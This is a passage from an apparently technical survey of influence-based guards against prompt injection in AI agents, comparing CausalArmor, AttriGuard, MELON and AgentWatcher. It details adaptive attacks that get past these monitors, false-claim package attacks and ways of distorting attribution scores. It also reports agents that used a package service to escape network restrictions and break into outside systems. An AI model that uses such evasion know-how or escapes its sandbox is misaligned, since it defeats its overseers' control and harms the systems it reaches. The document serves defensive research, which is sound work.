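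With Llama, completion of travel tasks fell by roughly 20%. These tasks can need 18 tool calls, and each must pass its own test. If each legitimate call had a 1% chance of failing, an 18-call task would have a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it.

The second run roughly doubled the Llama agent's input tokens, from 22,770 to 45,419 per task. The Gemini agent's input tokens barely rose, because without the guard it had used many tokens carrying out the attack. These counts exclude the tokens used for rewriting and judging.

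Tests of AttriGuard's separate parts support its design, though some of the differences are small. With GPT-4.1 mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard only turned structured data into prose, and none succeeded when it also turned commands into reports. When the agent worked directly from the rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of the tasks instead of 70.6%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 34 tasks, which would make the difference three tasks.

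AttriGuard did much worse on Agent Security Bench, a second set of tests. Average attack success fell from 44–88% without the guard to 17–52% with it, depending on the model. He et al. attribute the remaining successes mainly to the scoring, which counts any use of certain sensitive tools as an attack, even when the user asked for it. That seems plausible, but they don't report how many cases it explains, so the guard's own failure rate on this benchmark is unclear.

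### MELON: hiding the user's task

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tool results and changes the user's task in the second run. The replacement is a neutral task, which is to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it. If the agent proposes nearly the same tool call without the user's task, the call probably came from the tool results, and MELON stops the run. AttriGuard, by contrast, treats a call that reappears in its second run as safe.

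MELON compares calls by turning each into a short description and measuring how similar the descriptions are in meaning. For emails, it compares only the recipients, because the wording can vary. It also stores every call from the masked runs, since an agent with a real task may follow an injected instruction several steps later than an agent without a real task.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut average attack success from 16.1% to 0.2%. Task completion without an attack also fell, from 80.4% to 68.0%. Repeating the user's request after every tool result raised completion to 76.3%, with attack success at 0.3%. The masked run roughly doubles the cost of model calls.

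MELON raised a false alarm on 9.3% of ordinary tasks, all of them tasks where the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from elsewhere. For example, one user asked the agent to pay a particular bill, which contained a request for payment to a stated account. The masked agent followed that request and proposed the same payment. Zhu and colleagues argue that such cases are real security risks, not mistakes. This is reasonable when a user tells an agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list, but less convincing for the bill, because the user chose the document and asked for exactly that payment.

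Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 48 worked through the agent's written answer, which MELON doesn't check. In the other 18, the original and masked runs made different tool calls, for example because the original agent already had information that the masked agent looked up again.

Zhu and colleagues call their defence provable, but the proof covers a version that averages the results of many neutral prompts. It shows that the probability of error falls exponentially as the number of prompts grows, provided errors on different prompts are independent. Independence is doubtful when the same model processes the same hostile text each time. Even if it holds, the error bound in their example with 100 prompts is e⁻⁸, or about 0.034%, not the 0.018% they state.

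### AgentWatcher: applying rules to influential text

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses influence only to decide which text to inspect. It shares some developers with AttnTrace, and its guard also relies on attention. A small model reads the context and the proposed action once. Software then finds the three short stretches of text that receive the most attention from the action's tokens and keeps about 200 tokens around each.

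A second model reads these extracts along with the user's task and the action, and applies 10 written rules about what counts as an injection. For agents that use tools, it applies a few more rules, mostly exceptions. For example, if the user asked the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor should treat instructions in that email as benign. An operator can edit the rules, and the monitor gives a reason for each decision.

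With GPT-4o mini on 200 AgentDojo cases, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22% to 1% or less, while task completion with no attack fell from 73% to 71%. The monitor's rules seem to account for most of this reduction, since attack success was the same when the monitor read the whole context instead of the influential extracts. Task completion was then 70%. Selecting the influential text mattered more for some long inputs, such as one set of code-completion tasks where it reduced the success of a simple attack from 10% to 3%. Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre GPU, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

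The rules also require the monitor to report an injection even if the agent ignored it. In one false alarm, a user had asked for a pencil set, and the monitor flagged a harmless email in which Alice asked for a light bulb. AgentWatcher might stop a correct call to pay Alice because the extracts included the stranger's email.

### What each guard compares, and when it errs

| Guard | What it changes | What it treats as a sign of attack | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
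|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Deletes the request, then each tool result in turn | The call depends more on a tool result than on the request | A call that needs a value from a tool | Influence shared by several tool results |
| AttriGuard | Weakens commands in every tool result | The call doesn't reappear | A long task, or two equally good next steps | An injected aim that fits the user's task |
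| MELON | Replaces the user's task with a neutral one | The call reappears | A task that tells the agent to follow a document | An attack on the written answer |
| AgentWatcher | Nothing; it selects text by attention | The selected text breaks a rule | A harmless instruction unrelated to the task | An instruction outside the selected text |

After a false alarm, MELON ends the run, while AttriGuard blocks one call and lets the agent continue. With CausalArmor, the agent can still make the payment on its second attempt if the cleaning model kept the account number.

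The rates also vary between studies. With Llama 3.3 70B, Zhu and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 1.3% against MELON, while He and colleagues measured 10.5% with a partly different set of attacks.

The defences differ more under adaptive attacks, which attackers adjust to get past a particular defence. On 61 AgentDojo cases, He and colleagues ran adaptive attacks with up to 200 attempts per case, using all three of AttriGuard's rewritings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard, 29.5% against PromptArmor and 82.0% against MELON. No standard attack had succeeded against any of the three defences on the same cases. With 500 attempts, the success rate rose to 90.2% against MELON and stayed the same against AttriGuard. With Llama as the agent, attacks succeeded in 9.8% of cases against AttriGuard and 41.0% against PromptArmor.

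AttriGuard clearly did best, but its 6.6% is only 4 of 61 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 16%. AttriGuard's developers, He and colleagues, also ran the tests themselves, and other attackers might do better. Wang and colleagues ran six adaptive attacks on AgentWatcher, which cut the attacks' success rates from 21–60% to 3–9%. Those tests used code-completion tasks with no tool calls, so the figures can't be compared with AttriGuard's.

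CausalArmor's most likely false alarm is a payment like the one to Alice. Her account number appears only in the directory entry, so removing the entry lowers the call's log-probability by about 18.4, or 0.92 per token for a 20-token call. Removing the request might make the call 22,000 times less likely, but that lowers its log-probability by only 10, or 0.50 per token. The guard would then flag the directory entry, even though the number is correct and the user asked for the payment. Ahad and colleagues found the same kind of shift in controlled tests of a reconstructed CausalArmor score. *Standing, Not Truth*, a 2026 paper on how agents choose between options, predicts that when an agent picks a product from a catalogue, the catalogue will outweigh the request every time because the request names no product.

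## Separating influence from authority

When an agent pays Alice using an account number from a banking tool, the tool's result has to influence the transfer but has no authority to determine who gets the money. A guard that measures influence will detect that the result strongly affected the payment, whether or not the result contains an attack.

The outside text, the proposed action and its authorisation all differ between an attack and a harmless task, so comparing the two can't show which difference a guard responds to. Ahad and colleagues therefore built matched cases that change one thing at a time.

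### Moving a value from the user to a tool

The 24 cases cover four actions, with six cases for each: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. Each case has one version in which the user states a required value, such as an account number, and another in which a legitimate tool returns the same value. The user's permission, the exact call and its intended effect are identical in both.

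Ahad and colleagues scored each call with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's leave-one-out comparison. The score is the request's support for the call minus support from outside text, so a call with a lower score looks more like an attack. Moving the value to the tool lowered the score in every case, with either Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 12B as the scoring model. With Llama, the request's support fell by an average of 0.43 and the tool's rose by 0.75. The value that moved accounted for 99.7% of the change with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma.

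An influence measure should behave this way, because the value came from the tool. But a guard makes a mistake if it treats the score as evidence about permission, because permission hadn't changed. At CausalArmor's default threshold of zero, the decision changed from allow to flag in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, and never from flag to allow.

Each case also has an unauthorised version, which calls the same function but changes something the user decided, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. Ahad and colleagues supplied these calls themselves rather than using an attack to produce them.

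| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when the value moves to a tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average difference between the unauthorised and authorised actions | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the unauthorised action looked more like an attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which the harmless move changed the score more | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Unauthorised actions caught with no false alarms | 12 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

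The unauthorised actions scored worse on average, so the score does contain information about attacks. Ahad and colleagues put more weight on the finding that the harmless move changed the score more. That comparison is weak evidence of how a guard would perform, because a guard has only one version of a case and one score to judge. The last row is more relevant, since it shows that a threshold low enough to avoid every false alarm misses 75% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. At a threshold of zero, the Llama score flags 75% of the unauthorised actions but also 62.5% of the authorised ones.

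Constructed cases can't show how often this happens in practice, so Ahad and colleagues also examined 29 consequential decisions from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. The request had more influence than any tool result in 75% of decisions where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 17% where the agent had to look it up. These rates are imprecise because they come from only 8 and 11 decisions, but they conflict with CausalArmor's premise that the request has the most influence when there is no attack. Kim and colleagues support that premise with combined results from AgentDojo, but a pattern can hold in combined results while failing in many individual decisions.

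Ahad and colleagues rebuilt the CausalArmor score from its published description because the code wasn't available. As a check, they ran a full reconstruction of the guard on AgentDojo, where 3.4% of attacks succeeded, somewhat more than Kim and colleagues had reported. In a separate test, the guard intervened in 18 of 26 harmless decisions. An intervention doesn't necessarily stop the payment, since the agent gets a second attempt. Cleaning the flagged text took about 2.4 seconds on average, and Ahad and colleagues didn't measure whether the cleaning made any tasks fail.

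### Authorised actions under two other guards

AgentWatcher, which applies written rules to influential text, mostly distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 24 of each, which is consistent with its rule about reporting injections that the agent ignored. An operator may want that much caution, but in these cases the flag shows that hostile text was present and doesn't show whether the proposed payment was wrong.

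In a separate test on 200 attacked inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to zero, but it also reduced task completion from 60% to 28%. When AgentWatcher raised a flag, the tested system cancelled the agent's pending tool calls and deleted earlier tool results. The drop in task completion may therefore be partly due to this response, and not only to how often AgentWatcher raised flags.

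AttriGuard does a second run on rewritten tool results. It allows any call that reappears exactly in that run and sends calls with different arguments to a judge model for a decision. Ahad and colleagues ran this process on 240 authorised and 240 unauthorised calls.

| | Authorised calls | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the second run exactly | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judge | 169 | 101 |
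| Blocked by the judge | 112 (66% of those judged) | 86 (85% of those judged) |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorised calls, but more than half of them never reached it. An exact match means the second run also proposed the unauthorised action, possibly because the rewriting keeps facts and a wrong recipient can look like one. Ahad and colleagues could not establish whether the conflicting text was the cause.

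These results show that testing the judge alone would give too favourable a picture of AttriGuard. They don't show that AttriGuard blocks authorised calls more often than unauthorised ones, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a block rate 36 percentage points lower for unauthorised calls to one 15 points higher.

### Following the action to its outcome

Blocking a call doesn't always make the task fail, because the agent can try something else. Ahad and colleagues therefore tested AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks, each with three kinds of outside text. They ran every combination five times with the guard and five times without it, for a total of 420 runs. Each cell below covers 70 runs.

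| Outside text | Unauthorised outcomes, without and with AttriGuard | Authorised outcomes, without and with AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0 and 0 | 41 and 35 |
| Agrees with the user | 0 and 0 | 60 and 52 |
| Conflicts with the user | 17 and 2 | 38 and 47 |

With conflicting text, unauthorised outcomes fell from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. The interval for that reduction is wide, from 4 to 43 percentage points, but it excludes zero. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that the guard would reduce authorised outcomes more when the text conflicted than when it agreed. They found the opposite, though the rise from 38 to 47 could be chance. All the conflict runs used one fixed form of hostile text, so they don't test an attacker who adapts to the guard.

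The effect of a block depended on whether the blocked call was authorised. In 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised proposal, the agent went on to achieve the authorised outcome. It never did so in the nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised proposal. An agent can still try the right call after a wrong one is blocked, but it may have nothing better to propose if the right call is blocked.

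The tested version of AttriGuard also had a bug. After blocking some tool calls, it skipped its check on the agent's next set. Of 168 consequential calls in the guarded runs, 18 went through unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised outcome. No other guarded run ended that way, so the bug appears to account for all the remaining unauthorised outcomes. A small patch restored the missing check in a controlled test.

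Ordinary task scores would have missed some of these failures, because in 13 of the 420 runs the agent passed the benchmark's task check without achieving what the user had authorised. Ahad and colleagues then had three models regenerate single decisions from recorded runs. In 23 of 78 comparisons, the new action had a different immediate effect but the task still passed, and in 22 of those the model had called the right tool. Evaluators therefore need to check a tool call's arguments and effect as well as the tool's name.

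### Permission for each part of an action

A source can have authority over one part of an action and not another. In the invoice example, the user has the authority to decide to pay Alice, and the directory has the authority to supply her account number. The stranger's email has no authority over the payment, the recipient or the account number.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, turn this into a method for labelling each piece of context separately for the choice of tool and for each argument. Suppose an agent has to email a contract to Alice, and its memory contains an old address that differs from the one in the directory. The old address is irrelevant to whether to send an email, but it offers a competing answer for the recipient. A piece of context is *valid* for a given part of the action if its source is authorised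 to decide that part and it supports the right answer. It is *invalid* if its source isn't authorised to decide that part and it offers a competing answer. Because validity requires permission, an unauthorised note isn't valid even if it contains the correct address.

The user's authority has limits too. Siu and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent can open the personnel database, but the employee isn't allowed to. The request has the strongest influence on the action and comes from an authenticated user, yet the action is unauthorised. A guard like CausalArmor would probably allow it, because it judges everything else against the user's request. Siu and colleagues distinguish between which inputs acted as instructions and what each source is permitted to access. An influence score can help identify the inputs that acted as instructions, but checking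 permissions requires access records kept outside the model.

Liao and colleagues tested whether models respect differences in authority, using 450 tasks in which the model had to choose the next tool call. They added a statement to the context and changed only its label, from trusted and current to untrusted and external. They kept the statement's wording and position the same, along with the stated rule about which sources could decide. In one task, for example, the right action was to exchange some items, but the added statement said to cancel the order.

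Across five open models, the label changed the audited tool or argument in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the right answer, and in 1.7% when the statement supported that answer. For competing statements, the rate ranged from 0.8% for the smaller Qwen model to 15.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

A model should respond when a competing statement turns out to be untrusted, so the 5.4% is not an error rate. Marking the statement untrusted corrected a wrong answer in 4.0% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 1.2%. Error rates give a better idea of how much the unauthorised text still affected answers. Models made errors in 6.7% of cases without the added statement, 9.5% with it marked untrusted and 12.2% with it marked trusted. If they had fully ignored the untrusted statement, their error rate would have stayed at 6.7%, so the label removed only about half of the errors the statement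 had added.

Stating the authority rule explicitly reduced the error rate with an untrusted competitor from 14.9% to 9.5%. Most of the gain came from Mistral, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek did not improve. Errors with *trusted* competitors also fell, from 15.9% to 12.2%, so the rule seems to have made models more accurate in general rather than making them filter by source.

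The labels in these tests were plain text, which an attacker could imitate. People also disagree about what a source may decide. Three outside annotators relabelled a sample of 2,400 context-target pairs, and their consensus matched the original labels 78.9% of the time.

### How a trusted record can hide an untrusted one

Suppose the invoice agent's memory holds an old account number for Alice and the company directory holds the current one. The agent pays the current account. Deleting the old number doesn't change the payment, so the memory gets an influence score near zero and the payment appears to be based on the right source. But if the directory is unavailable next month, the agent may pay the old account. The score was measured with the directory entry present, so it doesn't show whether the agent would rely on its memory without that entry.

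This resembles the earlier problem of duplicate documents, except that the sources disagree, and the agent's correct answer makes the problem harder to notice.

To look for hidden dependence, Liao and colleagues compared three versions of each context:

1. The full context.
2. The context without one valid piece of evidence.
3. The context without that piece and without any of the invalid pieces.

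The revealing pattern is a right answer in the first and third versions and a wrong one in the second. It appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% across four models. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an outdated preference called for four. A small Qwen model correctly chose two. It chose four when Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorisation, and two again when they also removed the outdated preference.

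The third version helps rule out the explanation that the model lacked enough information after the first removal. It doesn't identify which invalid piece caused the error, because it removes all of them together. Liao and colleagues deliberately filled the tasks with competing evidence, so 2.4% isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents fail this way. An auditor can run the same test on an agent by removing the directory entry and checking whether the agent then asks for the account number, as it ideally would.

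More elaborate influence measures don't separate influence from authority either. Liao and colleagues computed interactions between pieces of context, using the Harsanyi method and a related Shapley measure. Combinations containing unauthorised evidence were stronger than expected when other evidence was missing. But when the comparison used other competing evidence with the same role, the excess slightly reversed. The interactions seem to have reflected a statement's competition with the right answer rather than its source's lack of permission.

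### When a lawful source makes a claim about someone else

Permission for each argument still isn't enough when a user asks an agent to choose among options. *Standing, Not Truth* gives the example of a coding agent that has to install a package for managing connections. One candidate, connreef, has 69 times as many weekly downloads as its rival, poolwarden, and its latest release came 14 months later. But poolwarden's publisher falsely writes in the package description that poolwarden is the maintained successor and that connreef's development is frozen, and the agent installs poolwarden.

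The description contains no instruction, and the publisher posted it through its own account. Three common checks all give a correct answer and still let the attack through:

- *Origin.* The text came from the registry and from the package's real publisher. The user didn't name a package, so the name has to come from the catalogue. A rule must therefore either reject every name in the catalogue or accept the attacker's.
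- *Influence.* Package descriptions are supposed to affect the choice. A strong effect is no sign that anything has gone wrong.
- *Fit with the user's goal.* The user wanted a suitable package installed, and the agent is trying to install one.

*Standing, Not Truth* proposes checking whether a speaker has *standing*, meaning that it is entitled to make a particular claim about a particular subject. A speaker has standing if it is talking about itself, or if the platform has authorised it to make that kind of claim. For example, a publisher may describe its own package. The registry may mark any package as deprecated, and it could let recognised security teams publish warnings. Nobody has to find out whether connreef is really frozen, which a registry may have no way of knowing. By the same rule, Alice may announce that she has changed banks, but a stranger may not.

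In the tested system, a language model finds claims about competing packages in each description. Software then checks who made each claim against the registry's publisher records, removes any offending sentence and has the agent choose again. The table covers 131 constructed attacks that had succeeded against two models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 348 ordinary choices by gpt-oss-120b.

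| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Ordinary choices disturbed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing check with sentence removal | 130 | 0 |
| AttriGuard | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL, permissive policy | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting every description | 131 | 40 |

The strict version of CaMeL stops the attacks by refusing every task, since every package name comes from an untrusted source. The comparison shows that the missing check is separate from the others, and that making those stricter can't replace it. It isn't a fair ranking, because AttriGuard and CaMeL weren't designed for this attack.

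The check rarely flagged honest text. It flagged 6 of 645 real pairs of software packages or products, and at least three of those descriptions did make a claim about the other package. Individual decisions are less dependable than the low rate suggests. When a second model read most of the same pairs, it flagged four, only two of which the first model had also flagged.

Across thirteen other models, the attack using false claims succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, ranging from none for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo. In 10.3% of the successful attacks, the model still chose the attacker's package after the sentence with the false claim was removed. In 6.6%, it did so even after the package's whole description was removed, so part of the 10.3% reflects the models' own preferences or mistakes.

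Telling the model who is speaking doesn't work nearly as well. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the attack succeeded in all 72 test cases even when every description was presented as a statement by its publisher. Adding a warning that such statements were unverified reduced this to 51. In another test, 69 of 72 attacks succeeded when the package had a valid digital signature, and in half the replies the model gave the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature shows who published the package but doesn't give the publisher authority to speak about a competitor.

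The standing check also has gaps. It accepts lies that publishers tell about their own packages, so it misses ToolHijacker, an attack that optimises the description of the attacker's own tool. It also misses text that changes the criteria for choosing, because such text makes no claim about any of the options. It removes true warnings about a competitor unless the platform has authorised the speaker to give them. If a registry's operators forgot to authorise security researchers, the check could hide a real vulnerability from the agent.

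### The guard designers' reply

The designers of these guards don't claim to cover every case. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, excludes tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine the action an attacker wants. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that anyone can edit, an attacker only has to add an item. The paper argues that attribution makes no mistake here, because the user handed over the decision. Something else has to verify that the list is genuine. CausalArmor, by Kim and colleagues, similarly recommends using its guard alongside limited tool permissions and user confirmation for risky actions.

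This reply is sound for the to-do list, because no measure of influence can distinguish a genuine item from a planted one if the user has asked the agent to follow both.

The boundary is harder to place when the user delegates only part of a decision. In an example from He and colleagues, a user tells an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. An attack that makes the agent email Carol remains within AttriGuard's scope, because the page was never supposed to add a recipient. But an attacker who wants the email to go to Bob can change the page's language, and AttriGuard should allow the result. The false claim about connreef works similarly, since the agent was free to choose either package. The exclusion therefore has to cover attacks that pick among permitted options, which makes it much broader than an exclusion for tasks the user hands over entirely.

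In their own adaptive tests, He and colleagues found a related weakness in AttriGuard. Every attack that got past it aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker only had to hint that more information was available there, not command the visit, because looking something up is a plausible step in many tasks.

The exclusion also doesn't explain the blocked payments in Ahad and colleagues' tests. Looking up an account number for a payee the user has chosen is ordinary tool use, which these guards are supposed to permit.

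Deciding whether a case falls under the exclusion requires knowing what the user delegated. A request to pay Alice might allow the account number to come from the company directory, but not from an old memory or a stranger's email. AttriGuard passes the user's request to its judge but keeps no record of which sources are allowed to supply which arguments. If an operator records those permissions, software can check the proposed call against them directly, regardless of the influence score.

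## Why an influence score is not a security guarantee

An influence score describes one payment that an agent proposed, given the text in its input on that run, whereas a recorded permission applies to every payment the agent might propose. A guard that relies on influence scores can stop nearly every attack in a test and still offer no guarantee that it will stop the next one, because an attacker can write something that nobody tested.

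### One run and every possible input

Suppose a system pays Alice unless a supplier note contains the word "reassigned", in which case it pays Bob. Today's note reads "Thank you for your business." If an investigator deletes the note, the system still pays Alice, so the note's leave-one-out score is zero. Its Shapley value is also zero, because adding the note doesn't change the payment, whichever other sources are present. Both scores are correct, since the note had no influence on this payment, but whoever writes the note can choose whether the system pays Alice or Bob.

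Write f(x, s) for the payee when the note is s and the rest of the input is x. The leave-one-out test compares two cases:

f(x, s) = f(x, no note)

A security engineer needs a claim about every note an attacker could write:

f(x, s′) = f(x, s) for every s′

Noninterference, applied to the note and the payee, means that no change to the note can change the payee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token notes, so nobody can check this by trying them all.

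Random testing can't rule out possible influence. If an investigator tries 3,000 randomly chosen notes and the payee never changes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such notes would change it. But an attacker doesn't choose notes at random, and needs only one that works. A single note that reliably changes the payee proves that its author has possible influence.

Prompt injection resembles a keyword check in that an input's effect depends on its content. The agent pays Alice when the stranger's email is harmless but may pay someone else when the email is persuasive. A low influence score for the harmless email is therefore no evidence about how much a persuasive one would influence the agent.

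*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves an older, related result about attribution in general. It covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the whole change in the output, and *linear*, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular Shapley-based method, have both properties. For reasonably flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, because running the model many times can then answer it better than a complex attribution method. An engineer who wants to know whether a note can redirect a payment should therefore test notes with different content.

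Label tracking can have the same weakness if it follows only the code that ran. This is how CaMeL missed the leak through the variable "rich", a type of leak that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. LLMbda, the language that Garby and colleagues designed, avoids it by stopping some runs that look harmless. In one of their examples, a program tells the model that x is false, then sends a message setting x to true only if a secret is true. Marking the conversation as secret when the program sends that message would not prevent the leak. When the secret is false, the program never sends the message, so the conversation stays marked as public and the unchanged value of x reveals the secret. LLMbda therefore stops the program when it tries to send the message, even though the leak would occur in the run where the secret is false.

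### Inputs can distort the scores

So far we have assumed that the scores are accurate. In practice they are estimates, and an attacker who knows that a guard uses them has a reason to distort them.

Early evidence came from image classifiers. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to images that left the classifier's output almost the same but turned the explanation into one they had chosen in advance. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried. They also proved a limit on the effect for gradients. Among inputs that share an output, the explanation can change by at most

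largest curvature × distance between the inputs

where the curvature measures how sharply the surface formed by those inputs bends. Smoothing the network while computing the explanation reduces the curvature, and made the explanations harder to distort. The experiments used images, and none of the six methods removed parts of the input and reran the model, so the results don't carry over directly to ablation of text.

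Scores for text can also shift without an attacker. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes how paraphrasing or reordering the context can substantially change the attributions while the output stays effectively the same. Scores also vary with the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

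Some kinds of score are harder to distort than others. For example, He and colleagues reject attribution based on whether an explanation is plausible, because attackers can manipulate it easily, and rerun the agent instead. Wang and colleagues, who built AttnTrace, tried to produce malicious text that would change a model's output without attracting the model's attention. They found this difficult, even when the defender could use only the attention weights from a single layer. This is good evidence that the attack they tried is difficult on the one set of questions they tested, but a better attack might still work.

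Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory keep every tool result below CausalArmor's threshold, but argue that this is hard to do in natural language. They also advise operators to keep the scoring model secret or change it regularly, since an attacker who knew which model it was could test attacks on a copy. This is sensible, but it makes the guard's protection depend partly on the attacker not knowing which model does the scoring.

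People may also distort scores for money, because some proposed markets would pay suppliers of training data according to how much their data contributed to a model. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest supplier could raise its payment to between 185% and 643% of the honest amount. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found that one participant in a shared training project could substantially inflate its score while the model's accuracy stayed the same, so checking that the model still works would not expose the fraud.

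Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no payment rule can give every registered supplier exactly its Shapley value and also prevent a supplier from gaining by registering under several names. In their simplest example, a supplier who does this raises its share from a half to two thirds. They propose grouping data that appears to have the same origin before computing the values. In tests with copied and nearly copied data, dishonest suppliers received 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the new rule. Comparing data can't link a supplier's accounts if their data doesn't overlap, so the market then needs outside evidence such as account records.

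These results concern training data, but the theorem matters for any Shapley value computed over sources when an interested party can choose how many sources there are. An auditor who divides credit among documents should first find out who wrote them.

### What CausalArmor's bound assumes

A mathematical bound might seem to remove the need to trust estimates. Kim and colleagues prove one for CausalArmor, the guard that cleans any tool result with more influence than the user's request. The probability that an attack succeeds at any point in a run is at most

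T × |Y_mal| × e^(−(β + γ))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- T is the number of steps in the run.
- Y_mal is the set of malicious privileged actions, and |Y_mal| is the number of actions in it.
- β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when the cleaned text is absent. It is the smallest gap in log-probability between the authorised action and any malicious one, at any step.
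- γ measures the effect of the cleaned text. When that text is present, it must favour the authorised action over every malicious one by at least γ.

With the cleaned text present, the log-probability of the authorised action exceeds that of each malicious action by at least β + γ. The authorised action's probability is at most 1, so each malicious action has a probability of at most e^(−(β + γ)). Adding these limits over all malicious actions and steps gives the bound.

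Suppose a run has 10 steps and five malicious actions. If β + γ is 8, the authorised action is at least 2,981 times as likely as each malicious one, and the bound is 50 × e⁻⁸, or about 1.7%. If β + γ is 3, the authorised action is still at least 20 times as likely, but the bound is 2.49, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only when β + γ exceeds ln 50, or about 3.9.

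The bound depends heavily on how an analyst counts malicious actions. Kim and colleagues count tools, but paying the stranger uses the same tool as paying Alice. If every wrong eight-digit account number counts as a separate action, there are about 100 million of them, and β + γ must exceed 20.7 before a 10-step bound falls below 1. Counting only the accounts that attackers control would give a much smaller number, but the analyst would have to know how many there are.

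The assumption about γ is that cleaning works, meaning that whatever remains of the attacker's text makes the authorised action more attractive, relative to every malicious one, than it would be with no text there. Kim and colleagues state this assumption and describe their guarantee as conditional on it. The influence scores do not appear in the bound. Raising the margin τ makes the guard clean more text, which Kim and colleagues expect to increase γ, but they give no formula relating τ to γ.

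The bound also assumes that the guard detects the attack. If the guard flags nothing, there is no cleaned text to affect any action, so γ can't be positive. The attacker's text is also still in the input when the analyst measures β. If that text has made the malicious action more likely than the authorised one, β is negative and the bound is above 1. The result is therefore informative about attacks that the guard catches and cleans well, but not about those it misses.

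Kim and colleagues support their assumptions with experiments. Agents complete most tasks when nobody is attacking, which suggests that β is usually positive, and cleaning sharply reduces the influence of injected text. But β is a minimum over every step and every malicious action, so one bad case can make it low even when the average completion rate is high. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements after cleaning don't estimate γ for each malicious action.

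### What happens after a flag

Even a correct flag protects nobody until the system acts on it. If d is the share of attacks that a guard flags, and r is the share of flagged attacks that succeed anyway, the overall success rate is

(1 − d) + d × r

A guard that flags 95% of attacks sounds strong. If 10% of the flagged attacks still succeed, perhaps because cleaning leaves part of the instruction behind, the overall rate is 5% + 9.5%, or 14.5%. Most of the successful attacks are then ones the guard detected. (This assumes that every attack the guard misses succeeds.)

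Ahad and colleagues call a block "a state transition, not the final outcome", because the agent continues after being blocked. An evaluation therefore has to follow each run to its end and record where the money went.

In security engineering, *complete mediation* means that every request must be checked, whichever route it takes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a failure of complete mediation in OpenAI's internal tests. The test environment restricted agents' direct network connections, but a shared service for fetching software packages could make outside requests on their behalf. The agents used this service to get around the restrictions, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. A guard that scores only certain tool calls has the same weakness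 if an agent can achieve the same effect through a call the guard doesn't score.

The harm from a missed attack also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that filtering malicious text without limiting the agent's authority treats only the symptom. An attack that gets past the guard can do much less damage if the invoice agent can pay only approved suppliers than if the agent can pay anyone. The paper adds that limiting authority without considering untrusted influence deals with only part of the cause, since an attacker can still misuse the remaining permissions.

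### The case for influence scores as one layer

Influence-based guards can still be useful. Like most everyday security tools, such as spam filters, they reduce risk without proving anything about every possible input. At the rates in Ahad and colleagues' live runs, 1,000 hostile messages would lead to 29 unauthorised outcomes with AttriGuard, instead of 243 without it. An attacker who adapts would succeed more often, but an operator would still be much safer with the guard.

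Influence scores also let a guard intervene selectively. On DoomArena, the benchmark with adaptive attacks, Kim and colleagues compared CausalArmor with PiGuard, a classifier trained to detect injected instructions. Repeating the user's request as a defence takes less compute. All figures are for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Running time with no attack (unguarded = 1) |
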